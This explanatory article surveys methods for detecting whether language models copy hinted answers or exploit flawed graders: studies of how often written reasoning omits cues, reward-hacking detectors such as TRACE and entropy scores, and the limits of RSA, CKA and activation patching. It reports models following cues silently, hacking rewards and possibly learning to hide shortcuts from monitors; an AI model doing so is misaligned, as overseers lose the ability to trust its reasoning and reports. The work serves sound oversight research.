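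Another example from the study shows that a model can use a shortcut and a longer calculation at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento", so the model was using the state as an intermediate step. But the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they studied. When two routes support the same answer, blocking one may leave the answer unchanged.

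These are selected successes. The researchers gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had a clear guess about the cosine problem before they examined it. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model used the hint.

### How often models leave the cue out

Tracing computations takes too much work for thousands of answers, so most researchers measure how often the written reasoning mentions a cue that they know affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* lists four requirements for a faithful explanation. The steps must affect the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on those steps rather than on some hidden factor. The text must disclose all the critical causes, though not every detail. The reasoning must also meet the standards of its field, such as valid logic in mathematics.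 Measuring how often the reasoning mentions a cue mostly tests the third requirement, disclosure.

*Lie to Me* provides such counts for 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write long reasoning before answering. The counts come from 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and include only cases in which the hint changed the answer. The share of responses that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests found 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Differences of a few points mean little, because the result depends on who or what judges the text. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

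A model's use of a hint may be hardest to detect when the hint is correct. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, written reasoning is least informative when a model copies a right answer, which is also when the answer itself gives no reason to suspect a shortcut.

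*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 newer open-weight models with cues about the user's preferences instead of hinted answers. In one scenario, the model must take a position on a county vote about resettling refugees, and the context reveals the user's politics. The cue appears either in the user's message or in text that a software tool returns to the model. It either states the preference outright or leaves the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. The researchers checked whether the reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentions the cue.

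Every model recorded that decision less often both when it had to infer the preference and when the cue came from a tool. Moving the same cue from the user's message to a tool lowered the rate by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Failure to understand the indirect cues probably doesn't explain the lower rates, because each of the 11 models tested on this identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time.

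A monitor needs to know what share of answers follow a cue without recording the decision to do so. This silent share is F × (1 − V), where F is the share of answers that follow the cue and V is the share of those that record the decision. For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, 20% of all answers follow it silently. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in silent share between tools and user messages by at most 7 percentage points. Gema and colleagues left out responses in which a model seemed to recognize the test, since that could affect what it discloses.

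If a model doesn't mention a hint, that doesn't prove its written steps had no effect on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might prompt a model to write an argument it wouldn't otherwise have considered, and that argument might then lead to the answer. The text would leave out one cause of the answer but still contain real steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* notes the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but considers any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. When a model acknowledges a hint, an evaluator looking for shortcuts has useful evidence that the model used it, but a missing acknowledgment doesn't settle whether it did.

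### Cutting the reasoning short

A model that copies its answer can give it from the start, before doing enough of the calculation to work it out. An evaluator can test for this, even if the written reasoning doesn't mention the copying, by stopping the model partway through its reasoning, inserting the text that normally introduces its final answer, and seeing what it answers. If the model has only written "First, I'll split 24 into 20 and 4" but already answers 408 to a multiplication it can't do in one step, it probably got the number from somewhere else.

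Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this into a score called TRACE. They cut each response at several points, sample several answers at each point, and record the share that the grader accepts. They then plot that share against the percentage of reasoning kept. The score is the area under this curve, which is not the ROC curve used for AUROC. If the grader rejects every answer until 90% of the reasoning is kept and accepts every answer after that, the score is 0.1. If it accepts every answer from 10% onward, the score is 0.9.

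The researchers built the detector to catch reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to exploit a flaw in the task or its grading. In one math experiment, they put each correct answer before the question, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader also accepted any negative number. One model trained with that grader wrote a derivation ending in 115,200 and then answered −115,200. To label shortcuts in the ID experiment, they checked whether the model failed when the ID was a wrong answer. They set the detector's alarm threshold at the model's average score before this training.

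They compared TRACE with a reader, a larger language model that checked the written reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are real shortcuts with the share of real shortcuts that get flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. On math answers from one small Qwen model, TRACE came close to 1 and the reader leveled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the reader below 0.1. The reader did better when using the shortcut required computation. When the hint was an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the answering model had to write out the arithmetic, and the largest reader caught the shortcut.

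TRACE can also help when nobody has guessed the cue. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the ID numbers. They had planted that cue and expect real ones to be subtler. They also warn against penalizing high scores during training, because they expect models would then learn to hide the shortcut until the end of their reasoning.

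### Measuring certainty instead of success

TRACE needs a grader that recognizes the rewarded answer, and it needs many samples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, instead measure how settled the model is on any answer at all. After each step of reasoning, they prompt for the answer and record the probability p of every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then calculate the entropy,

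H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all tokens. If one token has all the probability, H is 0. If ten tokens share it equally, H is about 2.3. Low entropy means high certainty, so they use −H as the confidence at each step, and the area under the confidence curve is the score.

They tested it in three settings. With an explicit hint, a model with no special training is told in the prompt that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number. With an implicit hint, the model has trained on math questions whose index number is the answer, or on code questions preceded by their solutions. With a biased grader, training rewards correct answers but also any multiple of 5 in math, or any answer containing a "2" in code. For either kind of hint, an answer counts as a shortcut if the model gets the question right with the hint and wrong without it. For the biased grader, an answer counts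 as a shortcut if that grader accepts it and a fair grader doesn't.

The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The last row shows a simpler score, based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer at each step.

| Score | Math: explicit hint | Math: implicit hint | Math: biased grader | Code: explicit hint | Code: implicit hint | Code: biased grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
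| Entropy (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 or 0.928 | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| TRACE (Wang and colleagues) | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 | 0.601 | 0.708 | 0.759 |
| Probability of correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 | 0.630 | 0.749 | 0.307 |

(Zhang and colleagues give both figures for math with a biased grader, in different places.)

The entropy score is much faster than TRACE, taking 0.35 seconds per math question instead of 3.82, but it isn't always the most accurate. A detector can fail when the shortcut changes, as the 0.100 in the last row shows. A model that exploits the biased grader settles on a wrong answer, so the correct answer has a low probability throughout, and the detector ranks nine out of ten pairs in the wrong order. Asking the model how confident it was also worked badly. In most settings, models reported less confidence when they had taken a shortcut.

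Explicit hints are the closest case to telling a copied right answer from a calculated one, because the model hasn't trained on the shortcut and both answers are correct. The entropy score also does worst on them, reaching only 0.637 on code. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the length of code answers. The score also uses only the first token of an answer, and a model can predict an opening bracket with certainty long before it has computed what goes inside.

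The results for trained shortcuts look better, but the researchers found that detection was harder early in training, when a model had begun to use the shortcut but didn't fully rely on it. A warning would be most useful at that stage. They also report that GPT-4o, reading the written reasoning, did worse overall than the other detectors. Their published prompt for GPT-4o includes the response but not the question, so it couldn't have seen the hint. A reader with the full question might do better.

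### Does early certainty just mean an easy question?

A model may also be certain early because it knows the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on questions without hints. They tried to predict each model's final answer partway through its reasoning in three ways: forcing an early answer, training a probe on the activations, and having another language model read the text so far. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, the forced answers and the probe were accurate almost from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

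The researchers compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227 respectively, so that model's reasoning lagged behind its certainty even on hard questions. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also tended to settle on their MMLU answers earlier than the smallest one. A threshold that works for one model or kind of question may therefore fail for another.

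Excluding easy questions doesn't remove the problem. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) kept only responses in which the model needed its reasoning to reach a confident answer. On average, the models still settled on their final answers around the middle of the reasoning. Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often did so after only 13–23% of the text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The rest was often checking and hedging that left the answer unchanged. If a model solves a problem honestly in 200 words and then checks its answer for another 800, it has settled on that answer after 20% of its reasoning and would get a high TRACE score.

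The model used the reasoning before it committed to an answer to reach that answer. On competition math problems, Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by small amounts. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed numbers up to the point of commitment and removed the rest of the text, and in 95% when they kept the full text and changed only the numbers after that point. Early commitment can therefore come from a short, genuine calculation.

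Easy questions can't explain why the shortcut detectors worked in the hint experiments, though. Those experiments counted an answer as a shortcut only if the model failed without the hint or with a wrong one, so the shortcut group consisted largely of problems the model found hard, and the comparison group of problems it could solve. If easiness caused early certainty, the comparison group would have shown more of it, but it showed less. TRACE also still reached an F1 score above 0.8 when Wang and colleagues put hints only in the training problems from math olympiads, which were presumably harder than the rest.

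Both teams deliberately chose hard questions for their math tests, so their experiments don't show how often the detectors would raise false alarms on easy ones. In ordinary use, false alarms could outnumber correct detections. If 50 out of 1,000 answers were copied, a detector that caught 80% of those but also flagged 20% of the honest answers would flag 40 copied answers and 190 honest ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that long, unnecessary reasoning on easy problems can raise the TRACE score. They suggest measuring this effect on questions known to contain no hints and adjusting the threshold, but they haven't tested this. They also say their method is meant for tasks in which the model has to work toward an answer, and they saw models rely less on their written reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles.

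Forcing an early answer also shows only the answer the model would give if stopped there. A model might be ready to repeat a correct hint at that point, but then do the calculation and answer from that. Both detectors would tend to give it a high score. Changing numbers in the reasoning, as Scalena and colleagues did, could help identify such cases. If the answer changes along with the numbers, the written calculation affected it. If the model still answers 408, it may be relying on the hint, or it may have corrected the error without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* illustrates such a correction with a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13.

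## What do RSA and CKA show about how two networks compute?

An evaluator who can read two networks' activations can compare those as well as the networks' answers and written reasoning. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare how the two networks arrange the same inputs, without matching their units one by one. The score is high when both networks place the same questions close together and the same questions far apart. A high score on either measure cannot establish that the two networks work in the same way.

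### How the two scores work

To use RSA, a researcher gives the same inputs to both systems and records the activations at one layer of each. For each system separately, the researcher then calculates the distance between every pair of inputs and enters the distances in a table. The score is the correlation between the two tables. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 inputs give 4,950 distances per system. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, define the score in this way:

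RSA(X, Y) = ρ(d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ)) over all pairs i < j

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two systems' representations of input i, d is a distance, and ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation. A rank correlation uses only the order of the distances by size. It is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The researcher must choose the distance and the type of correlation.

For example, suppose an evaluator asks four yes-or-no questions, each with a hint. Let e (for "easy") be the hinted answer and h (for "hard") the correct one, where +1 means yes and −1 means no.

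| Question | Hinted answer e | Correct answer h |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −1 |

If one unit in a layer has the value e and another has the value h, the layer places the four questions at the corners of a square. Neighboring corners are 2 apart and opposite corners about 2.83 apart. A layer with only e puts A and B at one point and C and D at another, so each distance is either 0 or 2. The rank correlation between the two layers' sets of six distances is 0.5.

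Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. Its most common form is linear CKA. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other layer. The researcher first centers both tables by subtracting each column's average from its entries, and then calculates

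CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX multiplies the activations of two units, one from each layer, and sums the products over all inputs, so it is far from zero when the two units rise and fall together. The denominator makes the same comparison between units within each layer, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

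The formula compares units, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that comparing inputs gives the same number. For each layer, make a table of the inner products between its activations for every pair of inputs. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and here it measures how similar two inputs are to the layer. Multiplying the matching entries of the two layers' tables and adding the results gives ‖YᵀX‖². CKA is therefore closely related to RSA, but it uses similarities instead of distances. For the layer [e, h] and a layer with only e, CKA is 16 / (5.66 × 4), or about 0.71.

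### Which changes leave the scores the same

Rotating a layer's activations changes every unit's values but preserves the distances and inner products between centered points, so CKA and RSA with straight-line distance stay the same. Reordering the units is one such distance-preserving change, and a useful score has to ignore it because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues also argue for ignoring rotations because, if the starting weights are random and favor no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations doesn't change how training is likely to go.

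Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same positive number also has no effect on RSA or CKA scores. RSA's distances all scale by that number and keep their order, and in CKA the number cancels. This makes sense because the next layer can undo the change by dividing its weights by the same number.

The next layer could also undo a change that stretches some directions more than others, but this kind of change does affect both scores. Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity. They proved that a score unaffected by every reversible linear change can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs, provided that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. They also note that stretching affects training, since gradient descent fits the directions with the most variation first. Networks that start from different random weights tend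 to develop similar high-variation directions, and a score that ignored the amount of variation would lose this information. However, these directions can dominate the result.

Adding the same amount to a unit's activation on every input also doesn't change CKA, because CKA centers each unit's activations first. This matters for an evaluator who compares one model's activations on a set of questions with and without hints. If part of the model's internal response marks only the presence of a hint, and is the same for every question, centering removes it. CKA could then be 1 even though the hint changed the model's activations on every question.

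### The same layer with different answers

Suppose two networks both have the layer [e, h]. The first network's output depends only on e, so it repeats the hint, while the second's depends only on h, so it gives the correct answer. Their tables of activations are identical, so CKA and RSA are both exactly 1. The networks agree on questions A and D, where the hint is right, and disagree on B and C. They differ only in the weights after the layer, which neither score uses.

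An evaluator who asked only A and D would find identical answers and a similarity of 1, although one network copies and the other doesn't. Because e and h are equal on these two questions, a layer that contained only the hint and a layer that contained only the correct answer would also have a CKA of 1.

*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a limit on all scores that use only representations, including RSA and CKA. No formula based on such a score can determine how much the changes to a network's output-layer weights would overlap if it were trained further on two different tasks. For a single training example, the change is proportional to the activations entering the layer multiplied by the errors in the output. Suppose two tasks use the same network and the same inputs but have no labels in common. Their activations are identical, so any representation-only score gives the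 same value for the two tasks as it would for one task compared with itself. But their errors fall on different labels, so training changes different weights. Sweeney's measure of overlap between these changes is 0 for the two tasks and 1 for a task compared with itself.

Sweeney also found this problem in an experiment with a language model, where the text before the answer stayed the same and only the word for each label changed. The goal was to pick the best source of training data for a new task. Using activations alone gave the right choice 20% of the time, which was chance, while a measure that also used the errors gave it 66.7% of the time. Sweeney concludes that using representation scores to predict the effects of training requires an extra assumption about how errors relate to activations, not that the scores are always uninformative.

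### When a strong feature hides a weak one

Suppose a layer contains [10e, h], so the hint varies ten times as strongly as the correct answer. The table compares this layer with one that contains only e and one that contains only h, using the same four questions.

| Compared with [10e, h] | CKA | RSA (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with only e | 0.99995 | 0.87 |
| Layer with only h | 0.01 | 0 |

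The CKA with the layer [e] is 1,600 / (400.02 × 4), or about 1.00, and the CKA with [h] is 16 / (400.02 × 4), or about 0.01. Neither value depends on what the network does next. If the following layer gives 10e a weight of zero, the network's answer depends only on h and matches the h-only network's answer on all four questions. Its CKA with the network that copies the hint is still almost 1.

Even a small difference in strength can affect RSA. With [1.01e, h], CKA is 0.71 for e and 0.70 for h, but the rank correlations are still 0.87 and 0 because the distances are in the same order as before. The number of units also matters. A layer with 100 units that each have the value e and one unit that has the value h gives the same scores as [10e, h]. This is why, as Yamins and Nayebi note, two networks with matching kinds of unit can still have a low RSA score.

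Trained networks develop such imbalances by themselves. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to output an easy feature, the value of one particular input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, and it learned to output both perfectly on new strings. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) summarize this work in *Representation biases* and report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the network's last hidden layer, while the hard feature explained about 5%. Yet the two features had equivalent roles from that layer on, since the network computed each answer from it in a single linear step.

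One cause is that the network learns the easy feature first. Training the hard feature first shrank the gap but didn't close it. The other cause is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For instance, a network can check whether exactly one of two inputs is on by computing "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods have different intermediate values and spread the variation over different directions. The gap vanished when the researchers both trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of the four inputs it depends on. They found similar biases in transformers and image networks, although some combinations of design, training method and task weakened or reversed them.

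These biases produced misleading RSA scores. Networks that had learned both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on several easy features of the same inputs, even though the easy-feature networks couldn't do the hard tasks at all.

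A hint that states the answer is presumably easier for a language model to represent than the result of a long calculation. If the same bias applies, two models could score as similar because both represent the hint strongly, even if only one uses it.

A weak feature can also disappear without much effect on CKA. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google. They deleted the directions with the least variation from the activations of its last layer, one after another. Their threshold was the CKA difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random weights. The difference between the reduced layer and the original did not exceed this threshold until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether a movie review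 was positive had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. It crossed its own threshold when about 85% of the directions were gone and accuracy was 70%. A third measure, based on canonical correlations, crossed its threshold when about 55% were gone and accuracy was 75%, but it had the opposite weakness. When it was used to compare two BERT copies, the seventh layer of each copy came out less similar to the other copy's seventh layer than to any other layer in its own copy.

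### When the choice of inputs decides the score

Different features can also give the same distances by coincidence. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, give the example of one system that responds to shininess and another that responds to shape. If test objects with similar shininess also have similar shapes, as light bulbs and glossy balloons do, the two systems will have a high RSA score.

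They produced this effect with VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and the ten categories of CIFAR-10. They first trained a network normally and measured how far apart it placed the categories. Then they chose ten pixel positions, one for each category, with a similar pattern of distances, and added a colored pixel at the matching position to every training photo. A second network trained on these photos relied entirely on the pixel, classifying photos perfectly when it was there and doing about as well as guessing when it wasn't.

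On test photos with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two normally trained networks. The researchers also trained networks on photos whose pixel positions were either unrelated or inversely related to the first network's distances, and these networks scored much lower. On photos without the pixel, all the pixel-based networks had low scores. So how similar the same two networks appeared depended on the test photos.

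Another experiment used recordings from macaque visual cortex and images with a small colored patch. A network that relied only on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary images did.

The pixel or patch in these experiments was carefully placed to match another network's distances, and an accidental cue is unlikely to match them so well. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the structure of ordinary categories makes such matches plausible. Photos of dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles photos of airplanes, in shape, color and texture. Networks that use different features may therefore still place the same categories close together. To test this, the researchers positioned pixels according to a hierarchy of categories instead of a network's measured distances, with the pixels for living things near the bottom of the image and those for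 objects near the top. They report that this placement can also produce misleadingly high scores.

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) finds a related problem with CKA. When the test images cover many categories, the score mostly reflects agreement about the categories and provides little information about how the networks represent individual images. In its comparison, the lowest-capacity models scored highest. The paper attributes this to small models lacking the capacity for representations of their own and relying instead on the signal that any competent classifier produces. Testing only on dog breeds removed the differences between broad categories and revealed disagreements between designs. Similarly, two language models tested on a mix of history, arithmetic and programming questions might score as similar just because both separate the subjects.

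Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much the choice of inputs matters using vowels, for which they had an independent standard. Phoneticians describe vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which researchers can measure from a recording without a neural network. Khaous and Wisniewski used these resonances to calculate the distance between any two vowels, then compared the distances with those in 27 representations of speech, in 15 languages. The typical RSA score was 0.90 for pretrained speech and audio models and 0.85 for simple sound measurements that involve no learning.

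The gap to be measured was 0.0545. Using a different set of the same number of vowels changed it by 0.146 on average, while increasing the number of vowels from 5 to 28 changed it by only 0.005. A larger test set therefore doesn't help if it contains the wrong items. The rankings of models were stable across these choices, unlike the rankings of languages.

### Changing the score without changing the answers

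Researchers can train a network to have a chosen CKA score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, started with an image classifier that was 85.9% accurate. They trained it further to keep its outputs the same while moving the CKA scores between its layers toward a target. Raising the scores between all layers left the accuracy at 85.5%, and lowering them left it at 85.4%. They also made the chart of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

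In a layer whose similarity they had raised, a group of images from one category had moved far away from the rest. Their theorem explains why moving points can change CKA so much. If some of a layer's points move far in one direction, that direction dominates the table of similarities, but the next layer's output stays the same if its weights give that direction no influence. Even one image among tens of thousands can reduce CKA to almost zero if it moves far enough.

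High scores can also occur between networks that we wouldn't expect to share a method. Davari and colleagues compared the early layers of three networks: one that had learned to classify photos, one that had memorized random labels for the same photos, and one that was untrained. The first network had fairly high CKA scores with the other two, although its units detected very different patterns from theirs.

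The experiments with chosen targets show what is possible, not what usually happens. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that many applications may never encounter some of the changes they studied. They advise more caution when a researcher doesn't know how a model was produced, as with models downloaded from the internet. An evaluator who used CKA to certify models would have another reason for caution, because a developer could train a model to produce the desired score.

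### What a low score shows

A low RSA or CKA score shows that two layers arrange the tested inputs differently, so neither layer is a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other. The networks may still compute the same function. For example, the layer [10e, h] has a CKA of only 0.01 with the layer [h], even if both networks answer from h and the first never uses e.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out in *Not all solutions are created equal* how much a network's representations can change without changing its outputs. They studied networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no nonlinearity such as ReLU between them. Such a network maps an input x to W₂W₁x, and its hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. The hidden representation becomes QW₁x, so the distances between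 the representations of different inputs may change greatly.

With enough hidden units, a network can solve the same task with almost any hidden representation. Braun and colleagues found weights that perfectly solved a task about items in a hierarchy while the hidden representations formed a picture of an elephant. They also altered a ReLU network that recognized handwritten digits so that its activations on 1,024 images resembled two elephants, while its predicted labels on the training images stayed the same.

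Braun and colleagues also found conditions under which RSA tracks function. Among their two-layer networks, those with the smallest possible weights all have the same table of similarities for a given task, and so do those that are most robust to random changes in their weights. Within either group, different tables indicate different functions. But the two groups can have different tables for the same function, so comparing a network from one group with a network from the other can mislead. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs guarantees either kind of representation. Training often favors small weights, which may be why separately trained networks resemble each other as much as they do. An evaluator would need evidence that training had this effect on both networks before treating a low score as a difference in function.

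Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, is an extreme example of separating representation from computation. A toy version for addition keeps only the last two digits of every sum. To add 3, 4 and 5, someone adds a secret random number to each, such as 58, 81 and 20, which gives 61, 85 and 25. The computer receives only these results. It adds 61 and 85 to get 146, keeps 46, and then adds 25 to get 71. The person who knows the secret numbers adds them to get 159 and keeps 59. Subtracting 59 from 71 gives 12, the correct sum.

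The computer added in the same order as a program that computes (3 + 4) + 5, but its intermediate value was 46 instead of 7. If it used new secret numbers for every sum, the distances between its intermediate values would be unrelated to the distances between the true ones. An RSA comparison of the two programs over many sums would give a score near zero, even though they use the same algorithm.

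Full homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, and so any calculation built from them. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show that a system can compute systematically with representations designed to be unreadable. They offer this as a thought experiment and don't suggest that ordinary networks encrypt their activations. The encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suspect that similar limits push trained networks toward simpler formats.

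### What the scores are good for

Both scores can still support more modest conclusions. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA can match corresponding layers of two networks, even when the networks started from different random weights or have different widths. An evaluator can use these matches to decide which layers to compare by other methods. Kornblith and colleagues also found with CKA that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that networks trained on different sets of images resemble each other in their early layers but not in their later ones.

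*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) explains the scores in terms of linear decoders. Suppose a researcher assigns random numerical labels to the inputs, fits a linear decoder to each layer that predicts the labels from its activations, and compares the two decoders' predictions. Several popular scores equal the average similarity of these predictions over many sets of labels. The scores differ in how they penalize large weights in the decoder. In the layer [10e, h], a decoder needs a weight of only 0.1 to recover e but a weight of 1 to recover h, so a penalty on weights favors e. A high score therefore means that similar information is easy to read from both layers, but it does not show whether the networks use that information.

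*No Free Efficiency* (2026) takes high CKA between a network's late layers as evidence that they add little new refinement, but not that each layer passes its input on unchanged. A nearly perfect linear CKA score implies somewhat more, since Yamins and Nayebi proved that rotating and rescaling one layer then brings it close to the other. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network trained on both features looks like an easy-feature network partly because the two networks do share a computation.

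Two layers can have high RSA and CKA scores and still divide the work among their units differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra training goal that made each hidden unit specialize in one digit. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. Specialized networks compared with ordinary ones had an RSA score of 0.961 and a CKA of 0.976, not significantly different from the 0.958 and 0.976 for ordinary networks compared with each other. But on heavily blurred digits, the specialized networks were 28.2% accurate and the ordinary ones 31.8%, a small but statistically significant difference. A measure that compares how units relate to each other, instead of how inputs do, was 0.958 between ordinary networks but only 0.502 between specialized and ordinary ones. This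 measure complements RSA and CKA well when the organization of the units matters, but the difference it detected here was exactly the kind that the researchers had trained into the networks.

Several precautions make the scores easier to interpret:

- **Comparison scores.** In the vowel study, networks with no training had a typical RSA score of 0.50, a model trained only on images had 0.33, and the independent standard scored 0.99997 against itself. A score of 0.50 there meant no more similarity than the network's design provides without training.
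- **Enough inputs.** With 10 inputs and 10,000 unrelated random units in each layer, linear CKA is close to 1, because in both layers every input is about equally far from all the others. In tests with photos from 1,000 categories, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA became stable with about 10,000 images.
- **More than one measure.** Davari and colleagues recommend adding measures that are easier to interpret, such as the Procrustes distance. But Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a different measure alone can solve the problem of strong features, because most measures give more weight to signals that vary more. Treating all directions equally would give noise as much weight as useful features.
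- **Inputs that separate the features.** In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, Dujmović and colleagues call for experiments that change images to break the link between competing features. Researchers can also remove statistically the part of each table that the similarity of the inputs predicts, but the 2023 paper warns that such corrections may not be enough when nobody knows which feature is responsible.

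Separating the features helps most, but it also makes the scores less necessary for finding a shortcut. In the example, the hint is wrong on questions B and C, so a network's answers to them already show whether it copies the hint. CKA doesn't show this, because two networks with the same layer [e, h] get a CKA score of 1 across all four questions whichever feature they use. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, which at least tests whether the later layers can use what they receive.

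The scores also describe a layer's response to a whole set of inputs. They can't show whether a model copied one particular answer, such as 408 for 17 × 24, because a single input has no distances to compare.

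## What does activation patching show about the cause of an answer?

Activation patching tests causes directly. A researcher replaces some of a network's activations during one run with activations from another, then checks whether the answer changes. Unlike RSA and CKA, the method works on a single answer, such as 408 for 17 × 24.

### One patch, step by step

A common test task is indirect-object identification (IOI). The clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". The altered prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right next word becomes "John". The researcher measures the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

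1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. Suppose the logit difference is 3.
2. Run the model on the altered prompt. Suppose the logit difference is −1.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with the saved output from the clean run, and let the model compute everything after that head as usual. Suppose the logit difference is now 2.

The normalized effect of the patch is

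(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The researcher repeats the third step for other heads or layers to find those with the largest effects.

A patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For example, components that help the model predict a name as the next word behave alike in both runs, so patching them has no effect, even though the model needs them. The choice of altered prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. An evaluator who suspects that a model copied a hinted 408 could change the hint to 398 and look for components that carry the hinted number. Changing the problem to 17 × 23 would instead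 pick out components involved in the calculation.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures because each component of a transformer adds its contribution to the residual stream, the running total that determines the logits. Probabilities distort these contributions, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy may not reflect a contribution at all, because a patch that moves the logit difference from −1 to −0.2 leaves "John" as the answer.

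The logit difference can mislead too. A patch that only damages the model may make both names equally likely. In the example, the logit difference would then rise from −1 to 0, giving a normalized effect of 0.25 even though the patch added no information about Mary. Looking at the two logits separately can reveal this.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Putting clean activations into the altered run, as in the example, tests whether they are sufficient to restore the clean answer. A researcher can also put altered activations into the clean run to test whether the clean ones are necessary to keep that answer. The two tests often give different results.

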